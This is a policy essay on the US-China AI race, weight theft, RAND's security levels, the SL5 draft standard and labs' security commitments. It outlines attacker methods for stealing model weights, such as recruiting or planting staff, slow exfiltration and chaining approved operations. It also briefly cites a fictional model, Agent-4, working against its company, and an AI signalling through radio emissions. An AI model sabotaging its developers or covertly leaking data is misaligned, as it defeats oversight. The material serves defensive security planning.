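China is short of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, many of them weaker models.

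Chinese factories won't close this gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026). So far, China's shortage of chips has mattered more than its ability to add electricity faster, which Aschenbrenner feared would let it outbuild the United States. The shortage depends partly on how well export controls work, since Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing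 power at the end of 2025.

The United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China, but that doesn't mean Chinese labs progress at a seventh of the American pace, or even half. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 model was 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025. If Chinese labs had moved at half the American pace since then, the gap would have grown by more than ten months by November 2026. Instead, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind.

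Part of the explanation is probably that following takes fewer resources than leading. A follower knows which ideas worked, reads what the leaders publish, and can distill their models. These advantages shrink as the follower catches up, and a country that takes the lead has to spend resources on its own failed experiments. The shortage of chips should therefore hold China back more in overtaking the United States than in staying close behind. That is good news for a strategist who wants above all to reach superintelligence first, but it is less help to one who wants a year or two of margin for safety work, because there is no such margin if China stays two or three months behind.

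The lead also depends on how many chips each project can use, and no American lab has the whole country's chips for its research. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but these companies compete with one another and use much of that power to serve customers. If Beijing pooled China's chips in one project, the leading American lab might have only twice as many. Suppose a sevenfold shortage halves the pace of research, and smaller shortages slow it along the same curve. A twofold shortage would then slow China by only about a fifth, and a 2-month American lead would grow to about 4.6 months in a year, instead of the 8 months it would reach with a sevenfold shortage.

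A chip shortage does even less to stop China from using a stolen model. Including smuggled chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, China had the computing power of roughly 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is consistent with the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Kimi K3 runs on a server of eight B300 chips, which do about as much work as twenty H100s. If a stolen model needed the same, a tenth of China's computing power would be enough for around 10,000 such servers, each handling many requests at once. Older chips with less memory would be less efficient, but China could still run a stolen model on a large scale. It would lack the computing power for experiments and for training the next model.

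### Stealing an automated researcher

Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of an automated researcher. He expects this to erase the whole American lead, because the thief would progress faster as well as start from a more advanced point.

The earlier example can show when he would be right. An American lab is six months ahead when automated research triples its pace. China continues at the old pace until it has an automated researcher too, which takes six months without a theft, or two months if it steals the American one. The table gives the gap in capability a year after the American lab automated, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

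| | China then matches the leader's pace | A shortage of chips holds China to half the leader's pace |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 18 months | 27 months |
| Theft | 6 months | 21 months |

The theft removes two-thirds of the gap if China can match the American pace, but less than a quarter if it lacks the chips. In either case, China could close the rest of the gap only by going faster than the US once it had the model. Going a fifth faster would let it draw level by the end of the year. Aschenbrenner thinks China might go faster by building more and by skipping safety checks. The figures on chips make it unlikely for now that China could build more, but it's harder to rule out that it would gain speed by skipping safety checks.

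The thief's delay also matters more the faster research goes. In two months at triple pace, the leader makes six months' worth of progress. If automation made research 25 times as fast, the leader would make more than four years' worth in the same two months. It might then do something decisive before the thief had the stolen copy running, but it would have very little time to check that its own systems were safe.

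### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a theft is fictional. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, follows an American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese one called DeepCent through a race to superintelligence. The dates matter less than the sequence of events, because *AI 2027* says its forecasts are much less certain from 2027 on, and the forecasters later moved their middle estimate for fully automated coding back by about a year and a half.

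China starts about six months behind, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Its spies regularly pass on algorithmic secrets, but the weights are much harder to steal because OpenBrain has reached SL3. China's leaders think they can probably steal weights only once, since OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. They can steal Agent-1, the current model, or wait for a better one that they may no longer be able to steal. Waiting could gain them much more, since Agent-1 would speed up China's research by nearly 50%, while its successor, Agent-2, triples OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress.

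China waits, then steals Agent-2 in February 2027, about a month after the model appears in the story. OpenBrain detects the transfer but doesn't stop it. The American president orders retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power into one isolated and heavily guarded site. Russia also tries to steal the model and fails. It does steal algorithmic secrets, but they are of little use to it because it has no serious AGI project of its own.

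By August, DeepCent has tested the stolen model, put it to work and trained it further. It is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six. It still moves at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10% of the world's computing power against OpenBrain's 20%, and AI 2027 expects the gap to widen. So AI 2027 accepts much of the argument about chips. At least by the formula above, a company that had been moving at half speed for months should have been more than two months behind by August. Part of the difference probably comes from the remaining Chinese spy, who passes on American methods until the summer. OpenBrain's acceleration also explains some of it, because a faster leader makes the same amount of progress in fewer months.

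The assumption about chips has held up well so far. China's actual share of computing power is about the same as the scenario's forecast. However, the scenario has China pooling its resources from mid-2026, and several competing companies still build its best open models. The evidence for the security assumptions is weaker. Dean based the scenario's security forecast partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, which showed strong agreement that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops know the subject, but they are likely to be more worried about it than most people.

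The argument about chips also assumes that the leader can stop China from stealing more models after the first. If China could steal each new model a month after completion and run it a month later, it would never be much more than two months behind, however few chips it had for research.

In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks to shelve it until they find out what is going on. The managers have reason to hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is just two months behind, so a pause could hand China the lead.

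## What it takes to keep a state from stealing weights

OpenBrain had already reached SL3 when China stole Agent-2. RAND designed SL3 to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and an intelligence service can do things that neither can. Much of the security a lab needs against a state is therefore security it has no other reason to buy.

### How RAND measured the threat

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier labs, and most of the others came from national security agencies or the security industry. With their help, the researchers sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation.

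| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking tools |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals (or an insider with far fewer resources) | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure (or an employee's access) |
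| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State powers, and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so the same state can run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. The danger to a lab therefore depends on both how good the state's hackers are and how badly the state wants the lab's model.

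The researchers then listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. For most, they found a real attack that had worked on another kind of target. They included a few others because several experts vouched for cases that are still secret, or because most experts expected attackers to start using these methods soon.

The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20% chance of making the method work, and a 5 means more than 80%. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with only basic security. A method counts as working if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other obstacles remain, so a 5 doesn't mean an 80% chance of stealing a model. Most experts commented on a minority of the methods, some in words instead of numbers, and RAND settled on a rough middle of their opinions, not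 a true average. The scores are more useful for seeing which attackers can do what than as probabilities to multiply together.

RAND groups the 38 methods into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running the attacker's own code on the lab's computers, getting hold of passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that checks credentials, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine. A fifth covers methods specific to AI, such as distillation or exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. The other four are closer to traditional espionage: eavesdropping on a network or picking up the signals that machines give off; entering a building; tampering with something the lab buys; and recruiting, blackmailing or planting a member of staff. RAND notes that a spy can deceive a recruit by inventing an employer whose aims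 match the recruit's own, such as making a secretive lab more open.

These are alternative routes to the same file, so defending one does not protect the others. A lab with superb network security can still lose its model to a bribed technician. Suppose an attacker can try nine routes, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 61%. Closing one route completely lowers that chance only to 57%, while halving the risk on all nine lowers it to 37%. This is only an illustration, because real attacks chain several methods together.

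Eight of the 38 methods score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. One of them is training an agent to apply for a job at the lab. The experts gave a criminal gang at most a 20% chance of succeeding at this, an ordinary state operation roughly an even chance, and a top-priority one more than 80%. Gaining influence over the lab through an investor or business partner has the same scores. A lab that has only worried about criminals has had no reason to prepare for either method, and strengthening its defenses against criminals won't help much. For example, a more thorough background check still won't find a criminal record for an agent who doesn't have one.

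Attacking one more target also costs a state very little extra if its intelligence service already has a stock of unknown flaws in software such as web browsers, and the infrastructure to use them. An outsider who prices a break-in by the going rate for one such flaw, which can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars, can easily overestimate what the attack costs the state.

### What each level adds

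SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of measures any well-run company takes, such as installing updates promptly, encrypting files and guarding data centres. SL2 also requires keeping weights off employees' laptops.

At SL3, the lab keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places and restricts even its own staff's access to them. Researchers can use the model through software that the security team has checked, or run their own code on a machine that lets out very little data. If they need to work freely with the weights, they do it in a room with no network connection. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people use the machines that limit output, 50 use the room, and 20 make copies. Two people have to approve any change to the code that guards the weights.

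The trickle could be a gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 167 years to steal a 2-terabyte model, and a spy service that had taken over 50 researchers' accounts would need 40 months. But a thief may not need the whole file, because a compressed copy or a well-chosen part of it might work nearly as well. RAND therefore advises labs to assume the useful part is a tenth of the full size or less, which would cut the 40 months to four or less. SL3 looks strong against a lone employee but much weaker against an organisation that can take over dozens of accounts at once.

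SL4 assumes that the attacker can exploit many undisclosed software flaws, so the most important protections are built into hardware. The weights are stored on dedicated machines, behind equipment too simple to run an attacker's code. A physical limit on every connection keeps the total output below, for example, 5% of the size of the weights per year.

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until they reach a sealed region inside the chip. That region runs only code the lab has approved in advance, so even an administrator of the machine can't read the weights. Nearly all of RAND's experts thought this was important. In 2024, the versions for AI chips were immature and did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

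The lab also needs a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have dealt with state hackers, and the team must be able to veto decisions about products and networks. The lab must vet its investors. Any change to the code that guards the weights must wait at least a day for review, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' machines can't propose and approve one overnight.

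At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies in use, which are kept in special sealed devices. The lab rarely takes anything out of the isolated network, and doing so requires several people's approval. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month by any route, and each disc used to carry data out can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. The lab writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, and uses outside hardware only if an organization like a national security agency recommends it. Nobody works on the system alone. If the system breaks down, engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair it, however long the model stays offline. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet do all this.

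SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. A layer counts as independent if the lab believes it would hold even after every other layer had failed. An attacker with a 50% chance of getting through each layer would get through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% of the time and eight about 0.4% of the time. These figures assume that the layers have nothing in common. If the same administrator can switch off five of the eight, or the same manufacturer made the chips in all of them, the lab has fewer independent layers than it thinks.

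### The draft standard for SL5

RAND's benchmarks list measures, but a lab still has to combine them in a place where people can work. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, is trying to design such a place. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's participants include decision-makers from AI labs, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip suppliers. In March 2026 the group published version 0.1 of its standard, which focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

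Thiergart and colleagues assume an OC5 attacker, and they wrote their standard as a set of additions to the American government's general catalogue of security controls. Existing standards of this kind are a sound base but have gaps for AI. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, an analysis by the American think tank FAI, points out that these standards don't define model weights as critical data, and that the networks connecting AI chips have no points at which to inspect traffic.

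In the design, the lab develops, trains and uses its most dangerous models on a single air-gapped network, which can span offices and data centres in different cities. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

This network contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, the only places that hold the protected models' weights. Everything that uses the weights directly, including training and running the models, happens in an enclave. An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code there on the spot. Researchers can experiment quickly in the wider network, where automated researchers also run their experiments in confined environments with limited privileges.

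The signed-code rule would be hard on interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Researchers read weights directly and try one quick experiment after another. RAND noted that popular interpretability software already breaks the rules of SL3 because it gives users full access to the weights. The draft standard moves the work into the enclaves, where every new piece of code must be tested and signed before it runs. Amodei wanted a lead partly to give this research time to catch up, but researchers would spend some of that time complying with the security that protects the lead.

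The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors that prevent anyone from following them in. Wireless devices are not allowed inside. The rooms are shielded because computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The racks holding the weights have additional shielding that cuts the signals to a ten-billionth of their power, partly because an advanced AI might learn to send messages by varying them.

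Only people in the highest of five vetting grades may enter these areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times. Applicants fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, and investigators also interview applicants for the top two grades, along with people who know them. A private company can't check most of what a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough against this attacker. Thiergart has said that government clearance is too slow for AI labs, which also employ many foreign researchers they could not replace.

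It is also unclear how many people would have to work under these rules. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* quotes Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, as saying that most work at the labs doesn't require reading the weights, so the strictest isolation would affect only small groups. If so, Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown may be about right. But the draft standard requires every computer and access point on the air-gapped network to be inside the shielded areas, and anyone developing the protected models would presumably need that network. The two differ partly because RAND set out to protect only the weights, while the Task Force also wants to protect algorithmic secrets and prevent sabotage.

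The chips may be the hardest part to buy. An AI chip normally sits in a server, called its host, whose main processor controls the chip and can read its memory, so an attacker who takes over the host can get at the weights. Under the draft standard, the chip controls its own memory and can shut the host out. It decrypts data internally and encrypts the results before the host can see them. It also refuses any program without a valid signature and resists physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some of these protections, but they rely on a protected region of the host's processor to isolate memory and check code, and Nvidia does not claim that they withstand physical attack.

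An attacker might also get around code signing by running several approved operations, each harmless alone, in a particular order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that chips could check the order as well as the signatures, or that labs could permit only large blocks of operations that they have verified as a whole.

### What a slow cable buys

The last barrier in the design is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, which would take about 4.4 hours to transfer over a 1-gigabit-per-second link and about 18.5 days over a 10-megabit-per-second link. The table adds two slower links and the times for a thief who needs only a tenth of the file.

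| Speed of the link | Whole 2-terabyte file | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 25 kilobits per second (RAND's 5% a year) | 20 years | 2 years |

The upload limit still works after every other defence has failed. An attacker who has every password, controls every program and has evaded all monitoring still can't send data out faster than 10 megabits per second if that is the most the equipment can carry. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, although they have to get tighter as thieves get better at compressing weights.

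A transfer limit that makes copying the weights take 18.5 days gives the lab time to notice a theft, but only if it is monitoring the right systems. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most capable hacking groups go undiscovered for years. A more cautious lab would set the limit so low that the model is out of date before the thief has all of it. If copying takes six months, the stolen model is at least six months old when the last piece arrives. A rival that was six months behind would gain nothing, but one that was 18 months behind would still gain almost a year, less the time it needs to get the model running. The limit therefore has to be lower for a country with a longer lead.

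The lab can slow the cable only so far, because its own work has to go through it too. If a thousand automated researchers inside an enclave each write 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, they produce 1.6 megabits per second. A cable just fast enough for them would let the whole weight file out in 116 days and a tenth of it in 12. If nine-tenths of what they write is private reasoning, the enclave can delete it before sending the rest. The cable can then be ten times slower, and the theft takes ten times as long. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this, and they also suggest that the strong model could send out only the plan for an experiment and leave weaker models outside to carry it out. They have not set a figure for the cable's speed limit, since it depends on the model's size and on how long a lab wants to hold out against theft.

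A slow cable doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so the design also needs guards and searches. The cable also does very little to protect algorithmic secrets, because they are far smaller than weights.

A connection slow enough to prevent the theft of weights also hinders training a model at several sites at once. Each site calculates how to adjust every weight, and the sites have to combine their adjustments before going on. The adjustments take up roughly as much space as the weights, so a connection too slow to let the weights out is also too slow for the adjustments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers slow links as a way to enforce a treaty and compares this use with preventing theft. If each exchange of adjustments took ten hours, that might deter a developer from training across sites, but a lab whose weights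 could leave in ten hours would not be secure. Preventing theft therefore requires a much stricter limit than making joint training impractical does.

Thiergart and colleagues accept this drawback. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, enclaves can't connect directly to each other over a network, and data too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. They speculate that some kinds of training might need only one delivery a day, but they concede that training across several sites may be infeasible. If it is, labs would have to do their largest training runs at a single site. That would favor whichever country can bring the most electricity to one place, which Aschenbrenner feared would be China.

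### Why serving customers is the hard case

A lab can train a model on an isolated network and use it there for its own research. It can't sell the model that way, because customers use it over the internet. RAND assumed that commercial models have to be online nearly all the time, which limits how far a lab can isolate them.

A lab can put its weights behind a barrier that lets only text through, but a machine behind the barrier still has to process that text using the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that the calculation needs full access to the customer's text, the weights and the answer. A flaw in the software that handles the text could therefore give a stranger a way in. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that outsiders can't extract its weights. He contrasted this with the secret keys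 that protect banking and messaging. After decades of trial and error, engineers know that a machine can use such a key 100 million times without revealing it, but they have no comparable experience with models.

Output limits don't solve the problem for a popular product. RAND's example limit of 5% of the model's size a year would let a 2-terabyte model output about 25 kilobits per second. That is around 800 tokens a second, enough to serve 16 people at once at 50 tokens a second each, or 160 if compression shrank the text tenfold. Giving each server its own allowance wouldn't help, since a thief who controlled many servers could take a different part of the weights from each.

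*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a way to get more out of a strict limit. Text compresses much better than weights do, so compressing the answers allows a tighter limit, which hurts a thief more than a customer. The strongest model could also stay behind the tightest limit and answer a weaker model's questions with only a few bits at a time. The weaker model, whose theft would matter less, would write the full reply. This might work well when the weaker model needs a hint or a choice between options, but it seems less promising for a long piece of software that only the stronger model could write.

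RAND proposes copying the devices that guard the most sensitive cryptographic keys. These sealed boxes use a key on request but have no function for revealing it. A version for AI would hold the weights, run the model and allow some further training, with no command for reading the weights out. RAND thought this would be much more robust than its other measures, but it knew of nobody who had built such a device. A large model runs on many chips at once, so the boxes would have to exchange data quickly without giving attackers another way in. They also wouldn't stop distillation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise proposes hardware that protects weights where confidential computing isn't strong enough.

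In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wrote that no current facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a capable state's top-priority operations. He proposed that the American government start with small pilot sites that run finished models without training new ones. These sites could serve government users and, in an emergency, take in a model whose developer discovered only after training how dangerous its theft would be. A few hundred officials are much easier to serve securely than the public, because the government can vet them and bring them to the site.

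Thiergart has asked whether a lab at SL5 could still run models for users. The draft standard excludes the public, since its air-gapped network has no publicly accessible parts. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, once AI can automate research, a lab will get more and more of a model's value from using it internally. They may be right about that stage, but until then labs need revenue from customers to pay for their chips, and a lab that keeps its best model to itself will lose sales to competitors that offer theirs.

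## How well the labs protect their weights now

AI labs rarely say what security level they have reached. They have a decent reason, since a detailed account of their defences would help attackers. Outsiders have to rely on company policies, estimates by people with some inside knowledge, and incidents that become public. Anthropic has probably published the most about its security, including several changes of mind, so its policies are the easiest to compare with what it later did.

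### The attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic grades its precautions in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which don't correspond to RAND's similarly named levels. The company turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model had not needed these protections, but it thought its next models were increasingly likely to need them.

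Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the attackers that ASL-3 security is meant to stop, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state hackers running broad, untargeted campaigns. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, whether with new hacking methods or by recruiting an employee, and about ten non-state groups with similar abilities. The standard is therefore not meant to stop a Chinese state operation to steal Claude's weights.

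The defences might still hinder such an operation. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes what it planned for ASL-3. No employee would keep permanent, high-level access to the weights. Getting temporary access would require a reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware key. Researchers would get tools that work without direct access to the weights. The security team would plant fake weight files to catch intruders and sweep the offices for listening devices. Anthropic expected this work to occupy 5 to 10% of its employees.

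Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Opus 4 came out, and narrowed the range of employees the standard covers. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider. The word is misleading, because Anthropic applies it to anyone who has standing access to the systems that process weights, or can ask for temporary access, regardless of skill. The standard still covers the rest of the staff, who would have the most trouble stealing a model.

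Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained why in the policy's change log. One danger that ASL-3 addresses is that many people might get an unguarded model and use it to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference. The other danger is that a model might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

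Those reasons make sense for the dangers Anthropic had in mind, but not for the race with China, where one dishonest employee with access could be enough for China to get the weights. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders, so ASL-3 is weaker in this respect. Anthropic also loosened its standard eight days before having to meet it, which raises the suspicion that the company would otherwise have missed it.

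The cloud companies that run Claude raise a similar problem. Anthropic lists corporate spies among the attackers it should stop, and promises to document how it meets the standard on other companies' machines. Amazon and Google run Claude in their data centres and also develop competing models. It is unclear whether the standard holds against a spy who works for one of them and has physical access to the servers. Confidential computing would help, but in February 2026 Anthropic was still considering whether to study using it throughout its research, and it chose other projects first.

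### How a promise became a recommendation

In version 2.2, its policy in mid-2025, Anthropic also said it would need at least ASL-4 security, designed to stop states from stealing the weights, before training or deploying AI that could dramatically speed up AI development. This was in effect a promise to stop before building an automated researcher that a state could easily steal. Anthropic expected that it might need even stronger security. It had not yet worked out the details of ASL-4, but it called the required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

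Even this promised security probably would not stop every attack by a state. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, defines ASL-4 as stopping all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. A commenter on the essay took this to be roughly SL4, which should hold against a state's routine operations but not its top-priority ones. The commenter thought this was not enough, given how badly a state would want such a model.

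Nine months later Anthropic withdrew the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against states is now among the recommendations. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to argue convincingly that no team, even one backed by a leading state, could use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably take security around SL4. For the same stage, Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, closely monitor everything its staff and models do, and publish reports on the risks. It expects to lead the industry but says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

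The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it also gave a practical reason, citing RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies.

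Anthropic recommends that developers be safe from teams backed by top-tier states, but by RAND's definition those states' best efforts would defeat SL4, the level it recommends. Its policy also calls for security that matches the strongest plausible attacker, which might mean going beyond SL4 in practice. However, developers needn't defend against anyone bound by a credible safety agreement, so a deal with China could lower the requirement.

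In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that the policy leaves "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, was more mixed in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose, and it worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

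GovAI seems right that a promise Anthropic was going to break would have been worth little. But the old promise gave employees and journalists something definite to hold the company to, and the new one mostly doesn't. The retreat matters for the race-to-lead argument either way, because the lab that had gone furthest in promising to protect its weights from states decided it couldn't promise this alone. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though, since the old promise might soon have forced it to stop.

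### Security for the leader only

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the same division. Its remaining firm commitments depend on the competition. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only for as long as it thinks it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such a model have strong protections, Anthropic will match them, and delay if it has to. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a competitor without strong protections.

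This is awkward for supporters of racing, who want labs to be secure so that America can keep its lead, because Anthropic promises the strictest security only once it has a lead. That lead must be over every other developer, including American ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI were level, the commitment to delay would lapse even if China were two years behind both.

The July revision also clarifies when a model counts as able to automate research. The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must have plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Large speedups from AI tools don't qualify if overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are declining. This definition is reasonable for a company worried about runaway acceleration, but a rival would gain just as much by stealing a model that greatly speeds up research,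 whatever its owner's overall pace.

Anthropic used to promise all staff with regular clearance an unredacted copy of each risk report. Partly because the company is growing, it now promises one to at least 200 people and gives the others a lightly redacted copy. Security and openness conflict here, because giving fewer people the full report reduces both the number who can leak Anthropic's secrets and the number who can check its claims.

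### The roadmap, and what a month costs

Anthropic (2026) publishes its security goals, which are targets rather than commitments, in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The public version omits some details to avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees can read the full version, so a spy among them presumably could too.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier targets, includes a February list of possible security projects that covers much of what RAND says a lab needs to defend against a state. Among them are continuous vetting of staff in sensitive jobs, a system in which even researchers never touch the raw weights, and a search for the company's most valuable algorithmic secrets so that it could protect them better. By April Anthropic had chosen two projects. One was a small mock-up of its research under extreme security, with isolated networks, to find out how much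 slower people would work. The other was a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights, which helps against tampering but doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights.

In May Anthropic moved the first deadline for the mock-up from mid-May to the end of September so that the same people could work on more ordinary improvements. It also said it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it was more positive. It had built prototypes and run real work in them, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had also listed the controls it would need and started to introduce some, but had mostly left out physical security, which a full defence against a state would need.

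Anthropic's largest security goal is to broadly harden its systems against theft and tampering by 1 July 2027. The company thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of that year. If both dates hold, the most valuable model to steal will arrive about six months before Anthropic finishes the hardening. Anthropic also aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the improvements on a list that outsiders can't see.

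Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by over a month while it strengthened its protection against weight theft, according to the prospectus for its share sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the disclosure. The prospectus is better evidence than a policy document that Anthropic will sometimes delay training for security, since a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors.

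It also gives a rough idea of how much security work can slow a lab down. A month is about a third of the latest measured public lead, though the work probably reduced the lead by less than a month, because researchers can go on with experiments while a training run waits. Still, this was one round of improvements at a lab whose security standard still doesn't cover states that target it. A lab trying to reach SL5 would need many such rounds, or one very long one.

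Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November, but for different reasons. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei wanted six more weeks for safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model, such as hacking. He also said that staff from three outside organisations now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. That should make the company's safety claims easier to trust, but it also gives a spy service more people it could try to recruit.

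### The other labs' commitments

In May 2024, Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, which meant ordinary industry practice, and Aschenbrenner emphasized this admission. The company has since dropped that scale, and the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's levels instead. The framework recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 once AI is substantially speeding up AI research, and SL4 once it can fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google.

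These are recommendations for future models, so they don't show how much security Google has achieved. Google also warned that one developer's security would help much less if the others didn't match it, and Anthropic made a similar argument a year later. Neither company asks for SL5, even for AI that can do all its own research.

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI listed the kinds of controls it would use for models with "High" capabilities, including layered defences, restricted access and independent audits, but it didn't say which attackers they should stop. It had not yet written a standard for "Critical" models, and it promised to halt development until it had. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened security after fears of foreign spying, moving some of its most valuable technology onto offline computers, putting fingerprint scanners on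 certain rooms and blocking internet connections unless someone approved them. Those are real steps toward SL3 and beyond, though outsiders can't tell from the report how much of the company they cover.

xAI claimed in its 2025 risk framework that it could keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information. If true, that would be roughly the same ambition as ASL-3, but xAI published much less to support it. Meta promised in February 2025 to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". This leaves the company free to decide that good security costs too much. Meta had given away the weights of its main models until then, so it had less reason than the others to learn how to guard them.

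All these documents are more than a year old, and Anthropic's record shows how much a lab's position can change in nine months. The documents are better evidence of what each company thought it should do than of how secure it is in late 2026.

### Outside estimates

Outsiders have mostly rated the labs' security lower than the companies' statements suggest. Aschenbrenner compared the labs' security in 2024 to that of ordinary start-ups. *AI 2027* expected a leading lab to be at SL2 in early 2026 and working towards SL3, with protection against states "barely on the horizon". The Harrises' sources went further and described regular thefts by states.

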